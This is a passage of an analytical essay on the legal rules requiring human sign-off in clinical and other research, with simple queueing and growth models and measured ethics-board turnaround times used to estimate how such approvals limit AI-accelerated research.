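Besides board approval and an IND in effect, the company needs an investigator at each site to run the trial. The eCFR defines an investigator as an individual who actually conducts the study and under whose immediate direction participants receive the drug. Neither a company nor software can fill this role. If a team conducts the study, the investigator is its responsible leader.

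The sponsor must choose an investigator qualified by training and experience, and must obtain a signed Form FDA 1572 before the investigator begins. *Good Clinical Practice* (2012), a reference guide for people who run trials, quotes the FDA on the form's two purposes, which are to show the sponsor that the investigator and site are suitable and to commit the investigator to the FDA's rules. The investigator promises, among other things, to follow the protocol, to "personally conduct or supervise" the study, to make sure participants give informed consent and to report harm. According to FDA guidance, the form leaves out some of the investigator's legal duties.

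One of the commitments, that the investigator has read and understood the investigator's brochure, bears directly on whether sign-off is substantive or nominal. The brochure sets out what the sponsor knows about the drug and its risks. An investigator who signs the form without reading it has made a false statement, which is a crime if done wilfully. The FDA does not test investigators on the contents, though, so in practice the rule depends on their honesty and their fear of what inspectors might find after a patient is hurt.

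The American rules don't expressly require the investigator to be a doctor. Applied Clinical Trials' *Investigators and Sites Answers Questions About Good Clinical Practice* quotes informal correspondence in which the FDA accepted that a non-doctor could technically hold the post. That person would have to be qualified to conduct or supervise every aspect of the study, and the agency had found this to be "very rare". The text of the EU Clinical Trials Regulation is stricter, requiring a medical doctor or a member of another profession that the country recognises as qualifying because of its scientific knowledge and experience of patient care.

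The requirement for an investigator's signature is easier to remove than the requirement for an investigator. The FDA can waive IND requirements that it considers unnecessary, or that a sponsor cannot meet, if this creates no significant and unreasonable risk to participants. The agency received enough questions about waiving the Form 1572 signature that it drafted new answers in *Information Sheet Guidance for Sponsors, Clinical Investigators, and IRBs Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). Waiving the form would not remove the separate rules that make an individual responsible for the site.

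### Which duties people can delegate

Under the IND rules, a trial's sponsor may transfer any or all of its obligations in writing to a contract research organisation, a business that runs trials for others. The contractor then faces the same penalties as the sponsor would for failing to meet them. The contractor must be a "person", but a company counts as one, so a firm with very few employees could take on the sponsor's duties for many trials and automate most of the work. It couldn't transfer the obligations to the AI system itself, and it would still need people for certain roles, such as a monitor qualified by training and experience to follow each trial's progress.

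The international guideline on good clinical practice allows investigators to assign trial activities to others, but they keep ultimate responsibility and a duty to supervise. Their supervision should be proportionate to the importance of the data and the risk to participants. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of regulators and drug-industry groups, adopted the current version, E6(R3), in January 2025. The FDA treats the guideline as a recommendation, while under the EU Regulation, sponsors and investigators must take it into account.

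In American practice, investigators also name the people who do the more important tasks. Applied Clinical Trials describes an FDA warning letter of October 2008 to an investigator whose coordinators had taken participants through consent, decided who was eligible and dispensed the drugs. The FDA said the investigator should have listed them on Form 1572 as subinvestigators, team members who work under the investigator. People with minor roles need less paperwork. NIAID's *Guidance on Form FDA 1572 Sub-investigators* (2023), from the US infectious-disease institute, leaves doctors on short training rotations off the form, but their names and tasks should still be in the study records.

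If software decides who is eligible for the trial, it cannot be listed on the form, because a subinvestigator is an individual. The regulations don't forbid using software this way, but the 2008 letter suggests that the FDA would want a listed person to take responsibility for each decision. That person could check every case or approve the software's whole list in a minute. E6(R3) calls for proportionate supervision, which is a reason not to approve the list that quickly, since a wrong decision could expose a patient to a dangerous drug.

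The IND rules set no maximum number of trials or participants for one investigator. If AI took over screening and record-keeping, an investigator could lawfully supervise more patients than now, until an inspector no longer believed she was supervising them. Participants may receive the drug only under her personal supervision or that of a subinvestigator who answers to her, so a larger trial may need more subinvestigators.

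### Medical care and consent

Boards and regulators approve a study as a whole, but medical decisions have to be made for each participant. An earlier version of the ICH guideline, quoted in Applied Clinical Trials, made medical care and decisions "always" the responsibility of a qualified physician or, where appropriate, a dentist. The later E6(R3) is somewhat more flexible. The physician or dentist has overall responsibility, but other qualified health professionals can take that role where local rules allow, and suitably qualified staff can deliver the care and make decisions.

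These rules do not prevent software from reading a scan or recommending a lower dose, but a qualified person must be responsible for acting on the recommendation. National or state licensing law determines who may prescribe. If each participant needs ten such decisions and each takes a doctor five minutes, a trial of a thousand people requires more than 800 hours of doctors' time. AI could reduce this time by preparing the decisions, but the total would still grow with the number of participants.

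European consent rules add to these hours. The EU Regulation normally requires a qualified member of the investigating team to interview each prospective participant, and the interviewer and participant must both sign and date the consent form. A chatbot could explain the trial beforehand and answer questions at any hour, which some patients might prefer, but it couldn't replace the interview. American rules make the investigator responsible for obtaining consent but do not require an interview in these terms.

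### The European timetable

The EU Regulation also sets firmer deadlines for the authorities than American ethics boards have. A sponsor sends one application covering every country where it wants to run the trial. The country that leads the review has 10 days to check that the application is complete, and the scientific assessment may take up to 45 more. Meanwhile, each country assesses matters such as consent forms and whether its sites are suitable, then has five days to announce its decision. An application that raises no questions should have an answer within 60 days. Questions to the sponsor can add up to 31 days to the assessment, and advanced treatments such as gene therapies can take longer still.

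An ethics committee takes part in the review under each country's own law, and its refusal can block the trial there. The assessors must be people without conflicts of interest who together have the necessary qualifications, and at least one layperson must take part. But if a country misses its deadline, the conclusion of the scientific assessment counts as its decision. A trial can therefore go ahead without the last official's signature, as in the United States, though in Europe someone must at least have written the assessment.

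### Releasing the medicine and sealing the drawings

Even after a trial is authorised in the EU, the manufacturer or importer of the medicine must have a Qualified Person certify that each batch was made and checked to the required standard before it is released. European law requires this person to have a degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and usually at least two years of practical experience. Software can compare thousands of measurements with the specification, but the Qualified Person must still certify the batch.

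The United States gives the equivalent job to a quality control unit, which can be a person or a part of the company, and this leaves much more room for automation. In either place, the amount of work depends on the number of batches. A large trial supplied from a few batches needs few certificates, while a therapy made separately for each patient could need one per patient.

Engineers' seals can delay the building of a pilot plant or a high-containment laboratory, though they rarely matter in a drug trial. Only licensed engineers may do engineering work for the public in American states, and they seal the drawings. An engineer may generally seal only work that she did herself or that others did under her "responsible charge", which implies control over the work while it is under way. An engineer who receives a finished design from an AI system may therefore have to rework it or verify it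 in depth before sealing it. Many states exempt manufacturers' in-house work on their own products, so the seal probably delays new facilities more than new machines.

### One signature, one individual

Researchers now do much of this signing electronically, under the FDA's rules on electronic records, known as Part 11. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual, and no one else may reuse it or take it over. The organisation must verify the person's identity before issuing the signature. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship.

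A study director would break the FDA's Part 11 rules if she gave an AI agent her password and let it approve reports. The rules would not prevent her from approving a hundred reports that the agent had queued for her. A signature that doesn't rely on biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password, but after the first signature in a continuous session she only has to enter one of them. Part 11 therefore gives the FDA good evidence of who signed a record and when, but almost no evidence of whether the signer read it.

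| Step | Who must act | Legal source | Does the text require a human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of animal research (US) | A committee that includes a veterinarian | Animal Welfare Act | Expressly for the veterinarian, by implication for the rest |
| Safety study for the FDA | Study director | 21 CFR 58 | Expressly |
| Judgement that a human trial is reasonably safe | Named, qualified individuals | 21 CFR 312.23 | Expressly |
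| Filing the IND | Sponsor or its representative | 21 CFR 312.23 | By implication on paper, expressly if the signature is electronic |
| Start of the trial after FDA review | Nobody, if 30 days pass without a hold | 21 CFR 312.40 | No |
| Clinical hold | Division director or someone acting on the director's behalf | 21 CFR 312.42 | By implication |
| Full ethics-board approval | A majority of members at a valid meeting | 45 CFR 46.107–108, 21 CFR 56.107–108 | By implication |
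| Expedited approval | The chair or one experienced member | 45 CFR 46.110, 21 CFR 56.110 | By implication |
| Exemption from the Common Rule | Unspecified, except where a board must check protections | 45 CFR 46.104 | No, apart from those checks |
| Running a trial site (US) | Investigator | 21 CFR 312.3, 312.53, 312.60 | Expressly |
| Running a trial site (EU) | A doctor or member of another recognised profession | EU Regulation 536/2014, Article 49 | Expressly |
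| Participants' medical care | A physician, dentist or other permitted professional | ICH E6(R3) | Expressly, through the profession |
| Assessment of a trial (EU) | Qualified assessors and a layperson | EU Regulation 536/2014, Article 9 | Expressly, though the final decision can follow from silence |
| Consent interview (EU) | A qualified member of the investigating team | EU Regulation 536/2014, Article 29 | Expressly |
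| Release of trial medicine (EU) | Qualified Person | EU Regulation 536/2014, Articles 61–62 | Expressly |
| Sealing engineering drawings (US) | Licensed engineer | State licensing laws | Expressly, through the licence |
| Electronic signature on an FDA record | The individual to whom it belongs | 21 CFR 11.100 | Expressly |

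## Models of how far a required human step limits research output

Similarly worded rules can limit research by very different amounts. When an ethics board must approve each study, the effect on output depends on how long approval takes, how many studies the board can handle and what else slows the work. Simple models can relate these factors to output. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

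### The delay limit

Take a project that lasts one unit of time without AI. A fraction $f$ of it goes on waiting for approval, and the remaining $1-f$ goes on everything else. If AI does everything else $a$ times faster, that part takes $(1-f)/a$ and the wait stays the same. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the speed-up:

$$S = \frac{1}{f + (1-f)/a}$$

If approval takes a fraction $f$ = 0.1 of a project's time and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its original time, so it finishes about 5.3 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI the wait for approval remains, so the speed-up cannot exceed $1/f$, which here is 10. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl's 1967 paper on the limits to speeding up computers with extra processors. Liang cites that paper.

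| Share of time spent on approval | AI speeds the rest 2-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Approval matters more as AI improves. At $f = 0.1$, it takes a tenth of the time in a project done without AI, but more than half in one where AI has made the rest of the work ten times faster. Removing the wait for approval would then more than double the project's speed.

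How large $a$ might become is uncertain. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, reviewed reported speed-ups and concluded that AI at the time could make biomedical research about twice as fast. They suggest that future systems could speed up physical tasks by up to 25 times and cognitive tasks by up to 100 times. Even in their most advanced scenario, people give the final sign-off on ethics approval. The eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that AI would make designing and running experiments much faster, but thought large gains in writing and publishing were plausible.

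Some of the reported speed-ups shouldn't be used in the formula. One automated chemistry system in the review ran 688 experiments in eight days, 16 at a time, which was about 40 times faster than manual work. That is roughly four and a half hours per batch, compared with an estimated half a day for a single manual experiment. Most of the gain came from running experiments in parallel, which does little for a project waiting on one result.

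The formula also holds only if AI can speed up everything except approval, which is not true of most research on people. Suppose approval takes 10 percent of a project and required observation time takes 50 percent. If AI makes the other 40 percent ten times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its old duration, a speed-up of 1.6. Abolishing approval would raise the speed-up to 1.9. The approval rule therefore reduces this project's speed by about a sixth, compared with half for the desk-based project.

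Researchers can also use the time AI saves to do more under each approval. John Gustafson observed in 1988 that people with more processors similarly tend to tackle bigger problems. If a project still lasts a year, with a tenth of it spent on approval and AI making the rest of the work ten times faster, it accomplishes 0.1 + 9 = 9.1 times as much as before. This is far above the 5.3-fold gain for a fixed amount of work because one approval now covers a much larger study. The amount of work a rule lets people approve at once can therefore matter as much as how long approval takes.

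### The throughput limit

Let $H$ be the number of eligible signers, $h$ the hours each can give to approvals in a year, and $m$ the total hours of signers' time that each approval takes. Together the signers have $Hh$ hours, so the number of approvals a year cannot exceed

$$\frac{Hh}{m}$$

Twenty signers with 150 hours each per year have 3,000 hours in total, enough to approve 500 studies at six hours per approval. Halving $m$ to three hours or doubling $H$ to 40 people raises the ceiling to 1,000 studies a year, and doing both raises it to 2,000. In this formula, the AI system's speed affects the ceiling only through $m$ or $h$.

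Doubling the number of signers could take years if each needs a degree, a licence and practical experience. The hours spent on each approval can fall very quickly, either because AI prepares the file so well that it is easy to check or because signers approve it without really checking.

How much faster careful checking can get probably depends on the field. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify proofs, has greatly reduced the effort of validation in theoretical computer science. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes extending this to other sciences by having a person approve or reject each assumption the AI adds while software checks the reasoning. If that worked, $m$ would depend on the number of assumptions instead of the length of the work. But *Autonomous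 Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a polished paper can hide failures visible only in the code and the record of the work. A signer who also has to examine the code and the record needs more hours.

Many people can sign off on papers as authors, since any competent scientist can take responsibility for one. AI would also free scientists to spend more of their time checking papers. A scientist who spent 1,500 hours a year on this, at 50 hours a paper, could properly vouch for 30 papers a year. An ethics board whose members fit reviews around other jobs can add much less review time.

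### Why waiting alone does not cap output

Suppose researchers submit ten studies a week and each waits six weeks for approval. After the first six weeks, 60 studies are waiting at any time and ten are approved each week, the same rate as with no wait. Doubling the wait would increase the queue to 120 studies, but ten would still be approved each week once it filled.

This assumes that researchers keep starting projects at the same rate, but long waits may discourage them. In the Asimov Press essay on clinical trials, Ruxandra Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which estimated that bringing a therapy to market a year sooner raises R&D investment by 7 to 23 percent. A company's patent keeps running while it waits, so delay reduces what the drug can earn.

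### Queues near capacity

Shortages of signing time cause delays even before submissions exceed capacity, because submissions arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. Suppose a board can review $\mu$ studies a year and receives $\lambda$, with random arrivals and review times. In the simplest version, a half-finished review is expected to need as much further time as a new one. A new submission then finds an average of $L$ studies ahead of it, each needing $1/\mu$ of a year, and needs the same again for its own review. Its average time to a decision is therefore

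$$W = \frac{L+1}{\mu}$$

The number of studies in the system is the rate of arrival times the time each one stays, just as ten a week for six weeks made 60, so $L = \lambda W$. Substituting this gives

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The time to a decision depends on the gap between capacity and submissions, and it grows without limit as the gap closes. For a board that can review 120 studies a year:

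| Submissions a year | Share of capacity | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 6 days |
| 96 | 80% | 15 days |
| 108 | 90% | 1 month |
| 114 | 95% | 2 months |
| 118 | 98% | 6 months |

These figures are only illustrative, because real boards meet on fixed dates and may work late when a backlog builds up. But the steep rise in waiting time near capacity doesn't depend on the details. If every review took exactly the same time, the wait before a review began would halve but still grow without limit as the board approached capacity.

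If AI helped researchers submit six more studies a year to a board already handling 108, the average time to a decision would double from one month to two. Small savings in signers' time would shorten the wait just as sharply. If the board cut its time on each of the 114 studies by a tenth, its capacity would rise to 133 studies a year and the average time to a decision would fall to 19 days.

Amodei expects something similar in drug approval. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI would greatly speed up drug discovery and that "the pipeline will get jammed up". The FDA's 30-day rule for INDs avoids such a queue only by letting some trials start without the agency having read their applications.

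### When each study depends on the last

A laboratory can't make up for approval delays by running studies in parallel if it needs the result of one study to design the next. Suppose each study takes 46 weeks of work and six weeks of approval, so the laboratory completes one a year. If AI makes the work ten times faster, a study takes 4.6 weeks of work plus the same six weeks of approval, and the laboratory completes nearly five a year. Even if AI did the work instantly, the approval time would limit the laboratory to fewer than nine studies a year.

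One remedy is to approve several steps together. If a single six-week approval covered four successive studies, the wait per study would fall to a week and a half, and the laboratory could complete about eight and a half studies a year. The laboratory could also apply before it knows the previous result. If a study has two possible outcomes, the laboratory can submit a follow-up for each and use whichever fits. That removes the wait but doubles the number of applications, and planning two steps ahead requires six applications for every two studies it runs. If the board is short of time, the number of applications it can review then limits output, instead of the wait for each approval.

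People disagree about how much of science consists of such chains. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), thinks many, perhaps most, major discoveries in biology are independent of one another, so scientists could pursue them at the same time. He guesses that AI could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that AI could give 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

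### In effective researchers

A hypothetical institute has 100 scientists who each complete two studies a year without AI. Approval takes a tenth of each study's duration, and AI makes the rest ten times faster. The institute relies on 20 signers, who can together approve 500 studies a year.

| Situation | Studies a year | Effective researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 100 |
| AI, unlimited signing time, one study at a time | 1,053 | 526 |
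| AI, unlimited signing time, new studies start while others wait | 2,222 | 1,111 |
| AI, 20 signers at six hours per study | 500 | 250 |
| AI, 20 signers at three hours per study | 1,000 | 500 |
| AI, 40 signers at three hours per study, new studies start while others wait | 2,000 | 1,000 |

With 20 signers spending six hours on each study, the institute stays at 250 effective researchers however good the AI becomes. If it had 40 signers spending three hours on each study, but its scientists worked on one study at a time, the delay would become the limit instead of the signers' time, at 526 effective researchers.

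These figures treat all studies as equally valuable, which probably makes the throughput limit look worse than it is. An institute that could run 2,222 studies but get only 500 approved would presumably submit the most promising 500. If AI selection tripled the proportion that led to a useful result, the institute would get three times as many useful results from the same 500 approvals. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that human experts could help in the short term by pruning and reordering AI scientists' proposals, though that also takes human time.

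### Growth models and weak links

Economists have built a similar idea into models of growth. They treat production as a set of tasks and ask how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which they measure with an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a preliminary paper, the basic form is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

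where $Y$ is total output and $Y_i$ is the output of task $i$. The economists set $\sigma$ below one, which makes every task essential. Even if people had unlimited amounts of every task except one, total output would only equal the amount of that one task. They call such tasks weak links.

Now suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that accounted for a share $s$ of costs, while the output of the other tasks stays the same. Total output rises by a factor of

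$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

If people's tasks accounted for 10 percent of costs, output rises tenfold when $\sigma$ is 0.5, the same as the ceiling on the delay limit. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it rises only 2.7-fold. The gain shrinks toward zero as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

That result is harsher than the delay formula, which allows a tenfold gain even though nothing substitutes for approval. The difference lies in whether the human step can expand. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that can shift its budget between machines and people. When machines become very cheap for what they do, the laboratory can spend nearly everything on the human tasks. Taking his equation to the limit of infinitely productive machines gives gains ten times larger in this example:

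| Elasticity of substitution | Human step cannot expand | Budget can move to the human step |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |

The elasticity is probably close to zero for human sign-off, because if every study needs an approval, extra data analysis cannot replace it. In that case, there is no gain if the signers are already at capacity and no one else is eligible, and up to a tenfold gain if the laboratory can pay for more signers. A higher elasticity makes sense only where researchers can get around the requirement, such as by putting more work under each approval. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 describes tasks across the economy, so it is weak evidence about ethics boards or journal authors.

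Benjamin Jones also finds that the immediate benefit of slightly better AI depends on the share of the research budget spent on machines. If that share is 20 percent, a 10 percent improvement in the machines' productivity raises the rate of progress by about 2 percent. His model assumes that a laboratory uses a machine for any task the machine can do more cheaply than a person. A sign-off rule would add tasks that machines are not allowed to do, even if they could do them more cheaply. One of his examples, an economics project that uses confidential government data, includes getting approval from the US Census Bureau.

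### How long the weak links last

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a feedback loop in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. When machines improve at the pace typical of American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than on the existing trend. When they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks.

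A sign-off rule that no one ever repealed would create such a task. But in the slow simulation, keeping a few tasks human forever makes no visible difference for 75 years, because so many other tasks still need people. A permanent rule becomes important only once AI does nearly all the other tasks. This matches the delay formula, in which approval hardly matters at first but later dominates.

Jones and Tonetti build on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which has the same two possibilities. They write that bottlenecks may restrain growth in that model, but that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones expects the large gains only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, since people must still decide which hypothesis to test. The Conversable Economist's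 *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from his argument.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to this assumption about weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts much of the framework but expects automation sooner than Jones does, and therefore annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds, and Jones and Tonetti measured its past pace by asking ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when. None of these simulations includes a legal rule, so they can't show how much of any bottleneck comes from human sign-off.

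### Better drugs and faster trials

Amodei and Teslo disagree about clinical trials, a bottleneck that involves both approval and observation. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows trials, but he thinks much of the slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and detecting such a small benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would arguably have been enough. He thinks progress could still be very rapid with a delay of about a year per drug, provided that companies test many drugs at once and each needs only a few attempts.

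Teslo replies that the success rate of trials and their speed are separate variables. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, and AI may well improve on that, but a company would still need as long to recruit patients, ship the drug and wait for outcomes. She was responding to Amodei's February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and she attributes to Amodei the suggestion that trials will take one year. In the podcast transcript, Amodei says that trials will go much faster "but not infinitely fast", and Patel then supposes a year. The misattribution matters little because Amodei's essay had already given a similar figure.

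Teslo is right about success rates, but Amodei's argument depends on how *large* a drug's effect is. In osteoporosis, Teslo's own example, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly $31/(\ln r)^2$ fractures in total by the usual statistical standards, where $r$ is the fracture rate on the drug divided by the rate without it. That is about 630 fractures for a drug that prevents a fifth of them and about 65 for a drug that prevents half. If 10,000 people take part and 2 percent of untreated people break a bone each year, a trial of the weaker drug would have to follow them for three and a half years, and a trial of the stronger one for about five months.

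An AI system that designed drugs with much larger effects could therefore shorten trials greatly. If it only predicted more reliably which drugs would prevent a fifth of fractures, more trials would succeed, but each would take just as long. Osteoporosis research is already roughly in this second situation.

Larger benefits don't shorten every part of a trial. However well a drug works, researchers need to observe about 3,000 treated patients without a case of a side effect to be reasonably confident that it affects fewer than one in a thousand. Some harms also take years to appear. A commenter on Teslo's essay at Asimov Press argues that if a drug left every patient perfectly healthy within months, nobody would insist on a 15-year cycle of studies. That seems right for a drug that treats a fatal disease, but less so for one that healthy people might take for decades to slow ageing.

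Teslo's stronger argument is that finding such drugs depends on trials. AI systems in drug development learn mostly from laboratory and animal data, which are imperfect guides to human biology. Better predictions need human data from trials, so the learning cycle can go no faster than the trials. Amodei hopes that better cell and animal models, or simulations, will reduce the number of rounds needed. AI may also speed up the trials directly. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) reports a Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development analysis suggesting that AI tools could take months off tasks such as recruiting patients and monitoring results in cancer trials.

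For Amodei to be right, AI must find drugs with large, early effects without first needing decades of human data, and regulators must accept short trials as sufficient evidence. For Teslo to be right, most new drugs must have modest effects or outcomes that take a long time to appear, and institutions must change slowly even when the drugs improve. Teslo co-founded a project to make trials easier to run, and both she and Amodei want regulators to move faster. Who is right probably depends on the disease.

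Human sign-off would matter more if Amodei were right. Suppose a drug takes five years to test, and six months of that, or a tenth, is spent waiting for approvals. If better drugs and faster recruitment cut the other four and a half years to six months, waiting for approvals would take up half the total time.

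## Measurements of how long approvals take

In the models above, approval often takes a tenth of a project's time, an invented figure. Measured times suggest that this is too high for the approvals needed to start a long drug trial and far too low for a survey that an AI system could run in two days.

### Turnaround times at ethics boards

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covered 43 studies of American ethics boards and found that the boards' speed and decisions varied widely. Another review, *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, noted that nobody collected such evidence nationally, so most figures come from institutions' own records.

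The closest thing to a national figure comes from AAHRPP, which accredits institutions' programmes for protecting research participants. Indiana University's *IU HSO current quarterly report* lists AAHRPP's 2022 medians alongside the university's own. The AAHRPP medians were 42 days from submission to approval for studies that needed a full board meeting, 18 days for expedited studies, and 10 days for deciding that a study was exempt. According to AAHRPP's *Metrics on HRPP Performance*, accredited organisations supply the data themselves, so the medians leave out institutions that never sought accreditation.

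Some boards are much slower. Mount Sinai's *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report* shows that expedited review was no faster than full-board review, with a median of 62 days against 59. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research* reports expedited reviews of up to 341 days at another American medical centre. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, cites an average of 77 days in the Australian state of New South Wales. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* gives a median of 35 days, as reported by sites contacted for a multicentre study in lower- and middle-income countries.

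| Boards | Full-board review, days | Expedited review, days | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAHRPP-accredited organisations, 2022 | 42 | 18 | Median |
| Mount Sinai, 2024 | 59 | 62 | Median |
| The other American medical centre | 60 (16–211) | 51 (0–341) | Mean and range |
| New South Wales, 2012 | 77 (33–165), all reviews | – | Mean and range |
| 45 sites in lower- and middle-income countries | 35 (17–66), typical study | – | Median and middle half |

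It is hard to tell whether boards are getting faster. Relias Media's *New AAHRPP metrics show less IRB funding* gives a mean of 45.7 days for full-board review in 2010, which isn't directly comparable to the 2022 median of 42 because a few very slow studies can pull a mean far above the median. In one quarter at Indiana University, the mean was 37 days and the median 14. AAHRPP has also changed its definition of turnaround time, according to the University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics*. Approval times at the University of Southern California fell by an average of 23 percent over five years, according to its *HRPP Five Year Analysis* (2024), but the University of Pennsylvania's *IRB Submission Metrics* (2023) shows the mean time to a full-board review rising from 15.2 business days in 2015–16 to 19.1 in 2021–22.

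### What happens during those weeks

Reviewers spend only a few hours of this time examining the study. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* describes a Thai committee that met once a month, for three hours on average. Researchers waited about 30 days for its first reply. In the survey of lower- and middle-income countries, nine of the 66 sites had a committee that met less than once every six months.

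Much of the wait comes after the first review. In AAHRPP's data, full-board studies took a median of 14 days to reach review and 42 days to reach approval. In New South Wales, applications spent 45 of the average 77 days with the committee and 32 with the researchers, who were presumably revising them. If an AI system had answered the committee's questions the same day, the average would have fallen to about 45 days without any change in the rules.

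Researchers can also be slow to apply. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one quality-improvement study through 14 boards. The local investigators took an average of 45 days to submit it (standard deviation 32), and the boards then took an average of 14 days to approve it (standard deviation 6).

A long wait may therefore reflect a poor application as much as a slow board. At the medical centre with the 341-day review, studies without a sponsor took 71 days on average and sponsored ones took 51. Sponsors may employ people who know how to write an application, though the board may also have put their studies first. The extra time may also have been spent correcting real problems, but Hunter cites a study of ethics committees' decision letters in which most of the harms the committees identified were relatively minor. Turnaround times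 do not separate the time spent correcting an application from the time it spent in a queue.

Other delays are plainly administrative. IFP, a think tank that wants investigators to be free to choose their review board, describes a study of stored tissue samples that took two and a half years to approve. The university made the investigators use its own application writer, who needed six months to produce a first draft. An independent board that later read an anonymised description said the study would almost certainly have been exempt, with a decision in about seven days. IFP found the case through interviews and had a reason to look for bad ones, so it can't be used to estimate how often review goes this badly.

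### The same study before different boards

Comparing boards on a single study removes the differences between applications. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, researchers sent one protocol to 19 boards and another to 16. The median time to a final vote was 38.5 days, but a quarter of the boards took 10 days or less, a quarter took 83 or more, and the slowest took 130. No board objected to either protocol, so most of the difference in time did not affect whether the study could go ahead. Some of the slower boards may still have asked for useful changes.

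Boards often ask for different things. Twelve of the 14 boards that Patel and colleagues followed used expedited review, and two held a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* reports that boards given identical protocols sometimes asked for competing revisions. Unless local conditions justified the difference, at least one board must have asked for something unnecessary.

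According to the same review, board review burdens research, but the evidence is too limited to estimate how much, except for studies that several local boards review separately. The usual remedy for separate reviews is central review. In the INVESTED trial of influenza vaccines, central review took 81 days on average, compared with 121 for local review, according to IFP.

Even central review needs paperwork between institutions. *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes StrokeNet, an American network of hospitals that share one review board for stroke trials. In the first round, the hospitals took a median of about four weeks to sign the agreements that let the central board review for them. When the network replaced those agreements in 2022 and 2023, signing took more than 100 days on average, because the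 old agreements were still valid, so nobody was in a hurry, and many of the listed contacts had left. No trial had to wait for those signatures, so the 100 days should not be counted as a delay to research.

### What review costs in staff and money

Whether boards limit throughput depends on how easily institutions can add reviewing time. In January 2024, USC's review office had 23 staff for 6,149 active studies, or about 270 studies each. At a guessed $100,000 a year per employee, the office costs about $370 a year per active study, excluding board members' time. The Thai panel for clinical studies averaged 11 members, so its monthly three-hour meetings took about 400 person-hours a year, not counting the reading beforehand.

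These sums are small by the standards of medical research. The independent board that would have exempted the tissue study quoted a fee of $1,105. IFP puts the average standard NIH research grant at $664,000 a year. It also finds that independent boards charge about as much as universities charge industry sponsors.

Ethics boards also seem able to expand their capacity. USC raised its staff from 17 to 23 over the same five years in which its approvals got faster, though the figures don't show that one caused the other. StrokeNet's board belongs to a public university that finds it hard to hire quickly, so in 2020 the network added an independent board to take some of its studies. Independent boards reviewed 25 percent of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, according to IFP. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* summarises surveys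 in which boards with many submissions and experienced staff approved studies faster. None of this evidence covers a tenfold increase in submissions from AI. For smaller increases, the number of studies that boards can review seems to depend more on their budgets than on any fixed limit.

### Dividing up a drug trial

Ethics review is one of many steps in developing a drug, and published start-up times often combine several of them. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, cites a median of 784 days from the first submission to a regulator until a stroke trial opened at a site, and a median of 216 days from a kickoff call to a central board's approval. Min-Fu Tsan, his opponent in a dispute over whether review boards delay trials, holds that no data show that they do.

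Tsan's claim is too strong, since a trial cannot enrol anyone before approval and approval takes weeks. But Pearce's figures don't measure the board's part of the delay, because opening a site also involves contracts, training and drug supplies, and a kickoff call may come long before there is an application to review. His better evidence is a scheme that cut turnaround from 63 days to 18.8, which shows that a board can work much faster. It doesn't show that trials would start 44 days sooner. If a hospital needs three months to agree a contract and the board needs six weeks during that time, abolishing the board's review would not make the trial start any sooner.

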